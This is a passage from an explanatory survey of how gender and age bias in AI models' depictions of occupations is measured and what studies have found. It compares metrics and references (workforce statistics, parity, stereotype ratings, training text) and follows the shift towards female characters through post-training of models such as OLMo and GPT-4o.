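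Zhao and colleagues' formula is fragile near an even split. It counts judge as a male job because men hold 50.7% of the posts. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, pointed out that the majority gender in a category may not be the one that is unusually common there, so they compare each group's share of the category with its overall share. Women are about 47% of American workers, so judge, at 49.3% women, becomes a slightly female job. This moves the invented model's score from −9.4 to −1.1.

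Wang and Russakovsky also separate two directions of bias that the older formula combined. A model can predict a person's gender from the job, as in a story about a nurse, or predict the job from the gender, as when Kirk and colleagues had GPT-2 complete "The woman works as a". Reducing bias in one direction may leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

### Regression and odds ratios

A straight line through the five points splits the difference between model and workforce into two parts:

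model's share = 10.9 + 1.09 × workforce share

At the average workforce share of 37.5%, the line gives 51.8%, a shift of 14.3 points towards women. The slope of 1.09 means that differences between occupations are about 9% larger in the model than in the workforce. A slope below 1 would mean that they are smaller.

Van der Linden and colleagues fit a curved version of this line and measure the shift at the median occupation, where 36% of workers are women. Across their 41 occupations, the models overrepresented women slightly on average, but the pooled regression put women's share at the median occupation 6.1 points below their share of the workforce. The results differ partly because one is an average over all jobs and the other is an estimate for a typical job. The pooled estimate also looks unstable, since three of the four models had a positive shift when the researchers fitted them separately.

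Studies that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a story is about a woman, usually work with odds. A 60% share of women has odds of 60/40, or 1.5, and the 37.5% share of women among lawyers in the workforce has odds of 0.6. The odds ratio for lawyers is therefore 1.5/0.6 = 2.5. It is 2.4 for judges, 2.4 for farmers, 2.7 for carpenters and 15.2 for nurses.

In percentage points, the model is furthest off on lawyers and almost right about carpenters. In odds, its errors on those two jobs are similar, and its error on nurses stands out. Both scales are valid, but odds ratios become very sensitive near 0% and 100%. If the model's share of female nurses were 98% instead of 99%, the odds ratio would fall by about half.

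Logistic regression estimates odds ratios for several factors at once:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome, and *e* raised to the power *b*₁ is the odds ratio for a one-unit increase in *x*₁. For a categorical variable such as occupation, the ratio compares each category with a baseline. Gadhia and colleagues used artists as the baseline and got an odds ratio of 7.40 for nurses. If half of a model's artists were women, about 88% of its nurses would be women. Without the figure for artists, the ratio can't be converted to a percentage.

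A regression can also use the official figures themselves as predictors, as Stewart and Mihalcea do when they regress translation accuracy on income, female share and age. Dollars, percentage points and years aren't comparable, so researchers standardise each figure by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each coefficient then describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in its predictor. Among the five occupations, farmers are 0.8 standard deviations below the mean for female share, 0.9 below it for income and 1.2 above it for age.

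Standardising makes the result depend on the list of jobs. The female share has a standard deviation of 33 points across these five occupations and about 29 across the 40 in WinoBias, based on the shares published with that set. The same effect per percentage point would therefore produce a standardised coefficient about 14% larger on the shorter list, so coefficients from studies with different lists aren't directly comparable.

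### Five headlines for one model

| Score | Result for the invented model | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the workforce | 0.98 | The model mirrors the labour market |
| Mean gap from the workforce | +14.3 points | The model overrepresents women |
| Mean gap from parity | +1.8 points | The model is almost perfectly balanced |
| Mean distance from parity | 29.8 points (workforce: 27.2) | The model is more segregated than real life |
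| Amplification, by Zhao and colleagues' formula | −9.4 points | The model softens stereotypes |

All five accurately describe the same ten numbers. A reader who sees only one of the five can't work out the others, which is a good reason for studies to publish the percentage for each occupation.

### Workforce, parity, beliefs or training text

The choice of reference can matter even more than the choice of formula. Wang and Russakovsky had FitBERT, a tool that fills in blanks using Google's BERT model, supply pronouns for a list of occupations. They then scored the same outputs against four references, with a positive score meaning that the model was more skewed than the reference:

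- an even split between "he" and "she": +13.7 points
- an even split between "he", "she" and "they": +9.1
- the pronouns that occur with each occupation in English Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training text: +3.7
- the US workforce in 2016: −12.5

FitBERT amplified gender bias according to the first three measures and reduced it according to the last. Wang and Russakovsky warn against taking the workforce result as evidence that the model is unbiased, because it still leaned towards "he" overall.

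The argument for comparing models with the workforce is that anyone can check the statistics. When people ask a model for a realistic population, for example to try out a survey, a departure from the workforce is an error. But the workforce also reflects who was kept out of it. A model tuned to match American legal jobs in 1968 would have made about one lawyer in 20 a woman and shown no gap from the statistics. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore treat the statistics as a description, not an ideal, and note that some people would welcome extra women in high-status jobs as aspirational.

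Scoring a model against parity requires no occupational data, no matching of job words and no choice of country. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), a study of three image generators, argues for parity on moral grounds, saying that such tools "should aspire to shape a better future" instead of repeating today's inequalities. But users sometimes need output that reflects the actual workforce. If a model showed parity, someone who used its characters to plan protective clothing for carpenters would order half of it in women's sizes, although 3% of carpenters are women.

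This problem goes beyond jobs. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. Their own benchmark includes questions where treating groups alike gives the wrong answer, such as which of two racial groups is overrepresented among social service assistants.

People's beliefs are the natural reference if the question is whether a model has absorbed stereotypes, because a stereotype is a belief. Chen and colleagues used ratings published in 2003, in which people scored occupations from 1 (female) to 7 (male), and converted them to percentages:

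believed male share = (rating − 1) / 6 × 100%

The conversion takes the scale too literally. Someone who gives carpenters a 7 probably means "nearly always men", but the formula turns that into 100%. The ratings are also more than twenty years old. Almost nobody would want a model to match them, so a small gap between a model's output and people's beliefs is a bad result.

Mean gaps can't show which of two references a model follows more closely. In Chen and colleagues' results, the gap from beliefs is 5.4 points larger than the gap from the workforce for all ten models. The difference is the same for every model because subtracting one gap from the other cancels the model's output and leaves only the difference between the averages of the two references.

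Rank correlations can show which reference a model matches more closely. Chen and colleagues found that all ten models ordered the jobs more like the ratings than like the workforce. Some of the ratings' advantage may come from how job words were matched, though. The ratings score "writer" and "author" separately, while the official figures put both in one category. Giving different jobs the same number tends to lower a reference's correlation with any model.

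The training text is the right reference for measuring what training added, but it is available only for open models, and counting genders in it is rough. Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted gendered words in the same sentence as the job word. This method counts "The doctor told her to rest" as a link between doctors and women, even though "her" is the patient. The text can also be far more skewed than the workforce. In their sample, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and a model that copied this pattern would show no amplification when compared with the text.

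A percentage can't determine what one story should contain, because a story about a single nurse is realistic whether the nurse is a woman, a man or someone else. A share can be measured only across many stories, and the person who asked for one will never see the others. The argument for steering a model towards some reference therefore rests on the combined effect of what it writes for millions of people.

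Much of the research leaves this choice open. Wang and colleagues distinguish benchmarks that test facts from benchmarks that test values, and found that more than half of the 37 benchmarks did not clearly test either. They include in this group tests that have a model complete "The woman worked as", such as Kirk and colleagues' comparison with US labour data. They consider such tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to show that a model is right or wrong.

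Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose that the person using the model should choose the target. In their system for image generators, users choose an even split, national or worldwide statistics, or a mix of their own. The system then measures only how well the pictures meet that target, by adding up the squared differences between the target and actual shares. Nizam and Davis accept that people may reasonably disagree about the target, and that a user could pick a biased one. Their approach makes the choice visible but does not settle which target is right. For researchers who only want to measure a model, it is easier to score it against more than one reference.

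### Ten models scored both ways

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, did this for ten models and four countries. They collected official figures on 235 occupations in France, 415 in Norway, 325 in the United Kingdom and 314 in the United States. (The British number looks like 3,325 in the paper's text because a footnote mark runs into it.)

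All ten models belong to an older type that fills in missing words. Four are Norwegian, four English and two French. Touileb and colleagues built sentences from a gendered word such as "she" or "the uncles", a phrase for having a job, and an occupation. They used 28 gendered words and six phrases covering the past, present and future tenses. In French and Norwegian, they also matched the form of the job word to the gender. They then hid the gendered word and recorded the probability the model gave it. Averaging these probabilities gave a female and a male share for each occupation.

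Next they sorted the shares into three groups. An occupation counted as female if women's share was above 55%, as male if men's share was above 55%, and as balanced if both were between 45% and 55%. The parity score, which they call normative, is the percentage of occupations that the model treats as balanced. The workforce score, which they call descriptive, is the percentage that the model puts in the same group as the official figures do. The last three columns of the table show which occupations make up the workforce score.

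| Model | Country | Parity score | Workforce score | From female jobs | From male jobs | From balanced jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT | Norway | 16.2 | 39.3 | 22.3 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| NorBERT2 | Norway | 3.2 | 34.7 | 33.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| NB-BERT | Norway | 18.6 | 36.5 | 23.7 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| NB-BERT Large | Norway | 11.4 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| BERT | UK | 18.1 | 35.3 | 33.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
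| BERT Large | UK | 13.7 | 40.4 | 31.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| RoBERTa | UK | 0.2 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | UK | 0.0 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BERT | US | 17.3 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| BERT Large | US | 12.5 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa | US | 0.2 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | US | 0.3 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CamemBERT | France | 10.5 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 0.0 |
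| BARThez | France | 6.5 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |

Every model scored better against the workforce statistics than against parity, the normative standard. Touileb and colleagues conclude that the models are weak by that standard and that most reflect the real distribution "to a certain extent".

The second conclusion is too favorable to the models. The two RoBERTa models treated nearly every occupation as female, so they got the female jobs right and the rest wrong. Their workforce score of 34.6 for the United Kingdom equals the percentage of British occupations on the list that are mostly female. BERT's 35.3 is hardly better. Unless more than a quarter of the British occupations were balanced, a program that answered "male" every time would have beaten all four English models. The French models came close to answering "male" every time on the French list.

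The scoring also makes parity harder to reach. A model that gave each occupation a random share between 0% and 100% would land in the ten-point band about 10% of the time, giving it a parity score of 10. It would put a mostly female or mostly male job in the correct group 45% of the time, giving it a workforce score of around 40. Most of the scores in the table are close to these values. The gap between the two columns therefore comes largely from the width of the targets, and is little evidence of how accurately the models represent the labour market.

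The band of five points either side of 50% is sensible, since few people would call a job with 52% women unbalanced. But outside the band, the scoring ignores the size of the imbalance, so a model with 56% women among its nurses gets the same credit as one with 87% or 99%. At the edge of the band, a difference of one point can change the result. By these rules, the invented model matches the workforce on nurses, farmers and carpenters, for a workforce score of 60, and treats none of the five jobs as balanced, for a parity score of 0.

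Touileb and colleagues advise comparing models only within a country, because the occupation lists differ. For example, the same BERT model is in both English rows, but its workforce score is 35.3 with the British list and 43.3 with the American one, mainly because more of the occupations on the American list are mostly female.

### How precise the scores are

The first source of uncertainty is the number of texts per occupation. If a model writes *n* independent stories and a fraction *p* are about women, the 95% margin of error is roughly

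margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error on a share of 60% shrinks as the sample grows. It is about 11 points with the 75 stories per job that Chen and colleagues collected from each model, 10 points with Gupta and Brown's 100 pictures, and 8 points with Gadhia and colleagues' 160 stories. It falls to 1 point with the 10,000 profiles per job that van der Linden and colleagues requested from most of their models.

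The formula fails at the extremes. If all 100 stories are about women, it gives a margin of zero, but a model that writes about a man 3% of the time would still produce that result about once in 20 attempts. Also, even a large sample only measures how the model responds to the prompt used. Van der Linden and colleagues used a single prompt, so a different wording might shift their figure by more than its 1-point margin.

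Sampling too few texts can also make a model look biased. Even if a model matched every workforce share exactly, a sample of 75 stories per job would still show an average distance of about 4 points for jobs like lawyer, because random errors in either direction add to the distance. The signed mean gap avoids this because the errors cancel.

Researchers have to compare the margin with the right reference. Gupta and Brown note that their image generators made construction workers 97–100% male, with margins well above 50%, which rules out parity. But women are about 4.5% of American construction labourers, so 97 men in 100 pictures is compatible with the workforce.

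The number of occupations limits precision too, however many stories there are. If we treat the five jobs as a random sample, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.98 runs from about 0.74 to almost 1, and the interval for the mean gap of +14.3 runs from about +5 to +24. With 40 occupations, a correlation of 0.80 has an interval from 0.65 to 0.89. A regression on official figures has the same limit, because ten thousand stories about 40 jobs contain only 40 different female shares. If the software treats each story as independent, its intervals will be far too narrow. Gadhia and colleagues allow for this repetition by grouping stories with the same occupation and education. Their odds ratio for secretaries is 8.21, with an interval from 3.65 to 18.47.

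Occupation lists aren't random samples. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 jobs based partly on the base model's behavior in a trial run, and included some that men mostly hold but the model treated as female. They acknowledge that this could exaggerate the skew towards women, although nearly all of their 84 candidate jobs showed that skew.

Jobs with extreme statistics can produce a fairly high correlation by themselves. Swapping the invented model's values for judges and farmers still leaves an overall correlation of 0.65. The correlation among judges, lawyers and farmers alone is −0.87, so the positive overall figure comes entirely from nurses and carpenters. Many occupation lists consist largely of jobs with extreme statistics. To check for this problem, van der Linden and colleagues repeated their regression without the top and bottom 5% of occupations, and again with a method that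 gives unusual occupations less weight. Their conclusions stayed the same.

When researchers test many occupations, some differences arise by chance. With 40 jobs and a 95% confidence level, about two will seem to differ from the reference even if none does. Gadhia et al. and van der Linden et al. both use a correction that requires stronger evidence for each difference as the number of tests grows.

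Training adds variation that generating more stories won't show. Wang and Russakovsky trained the same image classifiers five times from different random starting points. Accuracy barely changed, but the fairness scores varied too much for them to rank the three designs they were comparing. Of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness score with no margin of error.

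## What the tests have found about gender

Early text generators mostly wrote about men at work. Since about 2024, most tests in English have found that chat models portray a higher share of women in most jobs than the workforce has. The ranking of jobs by share of women has changed much less, with plumbers and carpenters still at the male end and nurses at the female end. Nobody has established what caused the shift. Some tests from 2026, especially in other languages, still find that models overrepresent men.

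### GPT-2 and the labour market

Kirk and colleagues tested the smallest version of GPT-2, which in 2021 was the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They collected 396,000 completions of sentences such as "The woman works as a" and "The man works as a". Some prompts added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, and others replaced "the woman" or "the man" with a first name.

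GPT-2 gave women a narrower set of jobs than men. Eight jobs made up half of the completions for women, compared with 16 for men. The model described 14% of the women as waitresses and 11% as nurses, although only about 4% of working American women are nurses.

The model was more accurate about who does each job. The researchers found official categories for 44 of its 50 most common jobs and rescaled the completions so that women and men had their actual shares of the 2019 workforce. The rank correlation between GPT-2's female shares for these jobs and the official ones was 0.63. Its skew was also milder than the real one. On average, its female share was 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where women are less than a quarter of workers, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where they are more than three quarters.

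This test could not show whether GPT-2 wrote about too few women, because the prompts fixed the gender. The clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who asked a larger version, GPT-2 XL, for stories about people in various jobs and left the gender open. The main character was a man in 82% of the stories. However, GPT-2 XL is a base model, so some of its output may have had little to do with the prompt.

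### Do people write mostly about exceptions?

Kirk and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's gender skew was milder than the real one because people like to write about exceptions. If newspapers and social media mention male nurses and female plumbers more often than their numbers warrant, a model's training text will overrepresent both.

Ju and colleagues tested much the same idea in their study of "female carpenters" and "blue bananas". They scored each occupation from 0, for an even split of women and men, to 1, for a job that only one gender does, and checked whether writers used "male" or "female" more often with the high-scoring jobs. They found practically no relation, with correlations of 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia.

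The test may be too weak to rule out the idea. In a job that is 97% male, writers could point out the gender of every woman and still mention gender in only 3% of cases. Reddit comments are also a different kind of text from GPT-2's training data, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

On Reddit, the researchers found more mentions of gender in jobs that women dominate. This pattern was very small on Wikipedia, and smaller still when they had Llama 2, a Meta model, rewrite the Wikipedia articles.

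The researchers also read some of the Reddit comments. Most of those that mentioned the gender of someone in a mostly female job, such as "female nurse", were derogatory or sexually explicit. In a sample of 80 threads, the tone was most positive for men in mostly male jobs. A model trained on forum text therefore gets more explicit mentions of gender for nurses than for carpenters, and many of them are hostile.

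### The 2025 story-writing tests

Chen and colleagues put the same request to ten newer models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.2 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked for the opening of a story, with the full name of a main character who has a given job. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 jobs, or 7,950 in total. Software inferred the character's gender from the name and was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories that the researchers labelled by hand.

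Women typically made up 65% to just over 80% of the characters, depending on the model. They were at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 jobs, while men made up at least 80% in only five. In the median job, fewer than 20% of a model's characters were men, compared with 47.3% in the US workforce.

The mean gap was smaller than those medians suggest, at 14 to 29 points too many women, presumably because the gap was small for jobs at both extremes. Nurses were already nearly all women, and the most male-dominated trades stayed male in the models' output.

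All ten models ranked the jobs a little more like the human ratings from 2003 than like the labour statistics. Averaged over the models, Kendall's τ was about 0.65 with the ratings and 0.56 with the statistics, so out of every hundred pairs of jobs, the models put about four more in the same order as the ratings did than as the statistics did. For GPT-4o the difference in τ was only 0.03.

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, ran a similar test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. They asked for a persona or a short biography of someone in each of 63 jobs, 100 times for each prompt, and worked out the gender from pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". On average, the share of women in all three models' responses was higher than the share the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for those jobs.

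In many jobs that men dominate, only a small percentage of the people generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 were women, while the company's later GPT-4o-mini often generated mostly women. The share of women hardly changed between the two models for plumbers, carpenters, janitors and technicians.

Mickel and colleagues think companies probably intervened to raise the number of women. Based on private conversations, they add that developers seem to have known about the surplus but not published it. If companies did intervene, they don't seem to have aimed for an even split, because the share of women also rose in jobs where women were already the majority.

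Writing about more women did not remove the differences in how the models describe women and men. The researchers identified the words that distinguished women's biographies from men's when the prompt stated the gender, then measured how closely biographies followed the same pattern when the prompt did not state it. On average, the gap between women and men on this measure was larger for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-3.5. Nonbinary people remained almost absent. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 never wrote about one, and GPT-4o-mini did so in fewer than half of the jobs.

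### Following the shift through training

Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to post-training. Their evidence is a comparison of GPT-2 XL with two GPT-4o models, but GPT-2 XL also differs from those models in size, age and training text. The open OLMo models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can test the same model before and after each training stage.

Thaler and colleagues found that only 28 of 220 occupations leaned female in the text the Allen Institute for AI used to train OLMo 7B. "Homemaker" leaned most strongly, at 84.8%. The base model wrote about even fewer women than appeared in that text. The first tuned version, trained on example instructions and answers, wrote about many more. The final version, which also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, overrepresented women in most jobs.

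The table shows how far women's share of the model's texts differed from their share of the training text, in percentage points.

| Jobs | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Legal | −8.6 | +22.1 | +43.8 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

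The middle version was the closest of the three to parity, at an average of 21 points away. The base model was 35 points away, mostly because it overrepresented men, and the final version was 25 points away, mostly because it overrepresented women. Part of the difference between the base model and the middle version may be because the base model was given different prompts.

Gadhia and colleagues were able to follow OLMo 3 through one more stage of training. Their 19,200 stories cover 15 occupations, and half of the stories come from the unstated-gender test. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers.

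All three figures are relative to the base model, so most of the increase came in the first stage. The later increases are less certain. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.1 for the first stage and from 2.1 to 4.6 for the last.

Odds are hard to picture, so the next table converts them into percentages of women for four invented starting points.

| Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After checkable tasks |
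|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The bottom row helps explain why carpenters and mechanics stay male. Gadhia and colleagues' odds ratios, which compare each job with artists, are 0.006 for carpenters and 0.016 for mechanics. If half of the artists were women, fewer than 1% of the carpenters and 2% of the mechanics would be. Tripling such small odds raises the share of women by a couple of percentage points, while tripling the odds in a job near an even split raises it by about 25.

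An equal shift for every job can therefore appear to leave the trades unchanged. The regression assumes an equal shift, so it cannot show whether post-training affects carpenters differently from doctors.

At every stage of training, the share of women among the model's characters was higher than in the actual workforce for all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap grew with each stage. When the prompt stated the character's gender, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After each later stage, the stories about men varied more, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Post-training had made the stories about men much more varied but had barely increased the variety of those about women.

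A person's job affected how favourably the stories presented them far more than their gender did. Teachers were presented most favourably and mechanics least, a difference of 2.15 standard deviations. The difference between women and men in the base model was 0.20.

### Why the two base models disagree

Both OLMo studies found that post-training makes models write about women more often. Thaler and colleagues' base model underrepresented women relative to the American workforce, while Gadhia and colleagues' overrepresented them. There are four possible reasons for this difference.

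The way Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 occupations could have exaggerated the lean towards women, but it can't have created the lean, because nearly all of the 84 candidate jobs showed it. Thaler and colleagues' longer list includes boxers, goalkeepers, drummers and welders, which probably pulled their average towards men.

Thaler and colleagues discarded texts with both male and female words, which probably removed more stories about women than about men. But an average distance of 35 points, nearly all of it towards men, means that about 85% of the gendered text was male. To produce that figure from an even split, the rule would have to keep women's stories less than a fifth as often as men's. The same rule also left many stories about women in the tuned models' output.

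Labelling errors in the OLMo 3 study pull results towards an even split, so they could account for a few percentage points of the surplus of women in jobs held mostly by men. But evenly distributed errors can't turn a male majority into a female one.

Thaler and colleagues had the base model continue short openings such as "On a typical day, the nurse". OLMo 3's base model instead got a full paragraph announcing a personal narrative about someone's background, hopes and challenges, with gender among the details to fill in. That paragraph sounds like the introduction to an inspiring profile, and such profiles may feature more women than ordinary web text does. Half of these prompts also said the person had been to university, which by itself doubled the odds of a female character.

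OLMo 3 was trained on a newer collection of text than OLMo 7B. Gadhia and colleagues counted genders only in the instruction-tuning data, so their study doesn't show whether the newer text mentions more women at work. The newer text may contain more chatbot-written stories, which would pass on chatbots' preference for female characters, but this is a guess.

The prompts and the training text seem the most likely causes. Giving both base models both sets of prompts would separate their effects, but neither team did this.

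### Why the tuning data doesn't explain the shift

OLMo 3's instruction-tuning data mentions women only slightly more often than men, a difference that seems too small to explain the extra women in the model's output. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, so 51.9% of the gendered words are female, or odds of 1.08 to 1. A model that went from an even split to copying this ratio would make 52% of its characters women, whereas multiplying its odds by 2.31 would take it to 70%.

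The count also overstates mentions of women, since it includes words such as "miss" that often have nothing to do with gender, though the male list has the same problem with "pop". It covers everyone in the data, whether or not they have a job. When the researchers looked only at mentions of occupations, most of the 284 jobs they checked were associated mainly with men. If the model had simply learned who does which job from this data, tuning should have shifted it towards men.

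The older OLMo shows the same pattern. In its instruction-tuning data, 61% of the gendered words near job words were male, yet the share of women in the model's output rose. Installation and repair jobs fit especially poorly with the idea that models copy these counts. They appeared slightly more often with female words in the tuning data, at 52%, but the tuned model wrote about fewer women in those jobs than the original training text contained.

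Thaler and colleagues offer a better explanation for the preference stage. In the pairs of answers used to train OLMo 7B, both the preferred and the rejected answers leaned male, but the rejected ones leaned further, with an average imbalance of 20.4% compared with 12.8% for the preferred ones. Preference training moves a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones, so training on these pairs could increase the share of women in its answers even though both sets lean male. Nothing in the method would stop this shift at an even split.

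This can't explain the instruction-tuning stage, where OLMo 3 changed most, because that stage uses no rejected answers. The cause there may be a small part of the data. A model's response to a request for a story about a gardener probably depends most on the training examples that are stories. A total over all 2.1 million examples would hide a strong lean toward one gender in those stories. Counting main characters by gender in the stories alone would test this.

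### Switzerland and Iran

Nearly all of these comparisons use American figures. One exception is a 2025 master's thesis by Konstantina Timoleon at ETH Zürich, which compared open and proprietary models with Swiss labour statistics. According to Gadhia and colleagues, Timoleon also found a skew towards female characters when the prompt left the gender open. This skew therefore doesn't seem to depend on using American figures, though the Swiss labour market is not very different.

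Gender bias is harder to test in Persian, which has no gendered pronouns, because a model can leave out a worker's gender altogether. So Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked for names. They had GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen QwQ 32B each suggest a suitable name 100 times for a person in each of ten professions, and did the same in English. They also asked about academic subjects, sports and favourite colours.

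In both languages, nurses and psychologists mostly got women's names, and engineers, plumbers and carpenters almost never did. English prompts produced more women's names overall, and the difference was clearest for academic subjects.

Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that gender disparities are greater in Persian, but their index was higher in English for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash. The index is twice the average distance from parity, in either direction. An academic subject with 30% women's names in Persian scores 0.4, and one with 90% in English scores 0.8. The two results can both be right, because the models gave fewer women's names in Persian but their English answers were more one-sided.

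The study can't show whether the Persian answers match Iran's workforce, because Kalhor and Bahrak cite labour research without scoring the models against it. They contrast the lack of female engineers with a figure that women are about 70% of Iran's engineering and science graduates. Graduates are a poor reference for jobs, though, since Iranian women are much less likely than men to have paid work. Gender labels are also less certain in Persian, because the two programs the researchers used to infer gender disagreed on 13% of the Persian names and 3.5% of the English ones.

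### Tests from 2026

Two studies published in autumn 2026 complicate the finding that models now write too many women.

Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, collected 360 "day in the life" stories that ChatGPT wrote about nine professions. Most main characters in the technical and manual jobs were men, and most in the caregiving jobs were women.

The model was GPT-3.5, which was several years old by then and, in Mickel and colleagues' test too, put fewer women in male-dominated jobs than its successors did. Talukdar and Salmani wanted to compare Canada, Germany, India and Bangladesh, but they varied only the user account and the apparent location of the connection, and did not name a country in the prompt. Ten stories per profession and country are also enough to show only very large differences.

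*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. The World Bank led this study of eight models, including GPT-5.1, the most recent commercial model in any of the text studies described here. Four of the others are general open models, and developers had adapted the remaining three for India, Kenya or Nigeria.

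The researchers first surveyed 695 adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to create a reference for countries with little official data. Respondents rated who usually does each of 12 jobs and 10 household tasks on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

For the 12 jobs, the American answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, although only 30 Americans took part. The Indian answers had a correlation of only 0.42 with India's labour force survey, but 0.89 for five jobs in the formal economy, such as doctor and secretary. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to official surveys that miss many women in informal work. People described secretarial work as strongly female in the United States and mostly male in India, which shows why local references matter.

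The researchers then put the survey questions to the models and had them write scripts and other media about a person doing each job or task. The five general models' direct answers matched the local survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81. In the scripts, the score fell by an average of 0.72, towards men. If every script had one clearly male or female main character, the share of women would drop by 18 percentage points. Six of the eight models shifted significantly.

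The result conflicts less with the English-language story tests than it seems to. The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant when the researchers asked about Indians, Kenyans or Nigerians in English. The shift is also measured from the models' direct answers, and the average includes household tasks. If a model's direct answer is that the people who care for the elderly are almost always women, but its scripts put a few men in that role, that counts as a shift towards men, even though it involves a household task and not a job.

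The type of text probably matters as well. Chen and colleagues asked for the opening of a story, as in a novel, while Kazemi and colleagues asked for films and videos in many of their prompts. Men hold about 80% of the jobs shown in American film and television, according to research that Kazemi and colleagues cite, and a model that imitates screenplays may reproduce that. Image generators still lean heavily towards men. In Gupta and Brown's test of four Stable Diffusion versions, at least 97% of the programmers were men, and women were 1–18% of the scientists, compared with 48% in the official figures.

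Kazemi and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompts to reduce the shift. These generally helped, but the wordings a user would most naturally try tended to overshoot and produce too many women. Those wordings also moved the models further from what people in each country had said about who does the work.

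## What the tests have found about age

Far fewer researchers have tested language models on age than on gender. The largest study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025), concludes that models portray women as younger than men, although working women and men in the United States are about the same age. ChatGPT made women slightly younger than men in this study. It is harder to say whether that differs from reality, because the researchers compared ages by sex only for broad groups of occupations. Several newer tests instead measure whether a model would favour an older applicant for a job.

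Much of the *Nature* study concerns pictures. The researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google and Wikipedia, and women looked younger than men on every site. In photographs of celebrities on the film site IMDb, where the researchers knew the birth dates, women were 6.5 years younger on average. In an experiment, Americans found a picture of someone doing a job and then guessed the age of its workers. Their guesses were 5.5 years lower when the picture showed a woman than when it showed a man. These results may help explain what language models learn from the web, but the evidence about the models themselves comes from a measurement of embeddings and from résumés that ChatGPT wrote.

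### A gender line and an age line

The researchers took from WordNet 3,495 English words and phrases for kinds of people, including occupations such as "doctor" and other roles such as "neighbour". They placed each one on two lines in the embedding space of GPT-2 Large, one running from female to male and the other from young to old.

GPT-2 gives a word different numbers in different sentences, so a few single words would make unreliable end points. The researchers instead wrote 50 sentences for each end of the gender line. The two sets differ only in their gendered words, as in "he is a boy" and "she is a girl". They built the age line in the same way, from sentences that differ only in whether the person is young or old. A word's position on each line is a difference between two similarities:

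gender position = similarity to the male sentences − similarity to the female sentences

age position = similarity to the old sentences − similarity to the young sentences

They rescaled both so that the lowest of the 3,495 positions is 0 and the highest is 1. An age position of 0.8 therefore doesn't correspond to any number of years.

Words' positions on the gender and age scales had a correlation of 0.87, so words closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end. "Secretary" and "intern" were near the young, female end, and "chairman of the board" and "director of research" were near the old, male end.

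### Could the method produce the correlation?

A correlation of 0.87 means that a word's gender position accounts for about three quarters of the variation in its age position. This is surprisingly high for a list that includes words as different as "aunt" and "intern", and part of the correlation could come from how the researchers built the lines.

The end points for gender and age also carry other meanings. People often call grown women "girls", as Guilbeault and colleagues point out, so the female end may already lean towards youth. For the other models they tested, the old end included "senior" and "elder", which can describe rank as well as age. A chairman may therefore be placed near the old end because the post is important. Men hold more of the important posts, so a line that partly measures rank would also correlate with gender.

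The geometry of the embeddings can also inflate the figure. GPT-2's embeddings have a few coordinates that vary far more from word to word than the rest. Suppose one coordinate varies ten times as much as any other, and the two lines have nothing in common except a slight lean towards it, of 0.3 on a scale where 1 means pointing straight along it. The lines would be almost at right angles, yet the correlation between words' positions on them would be

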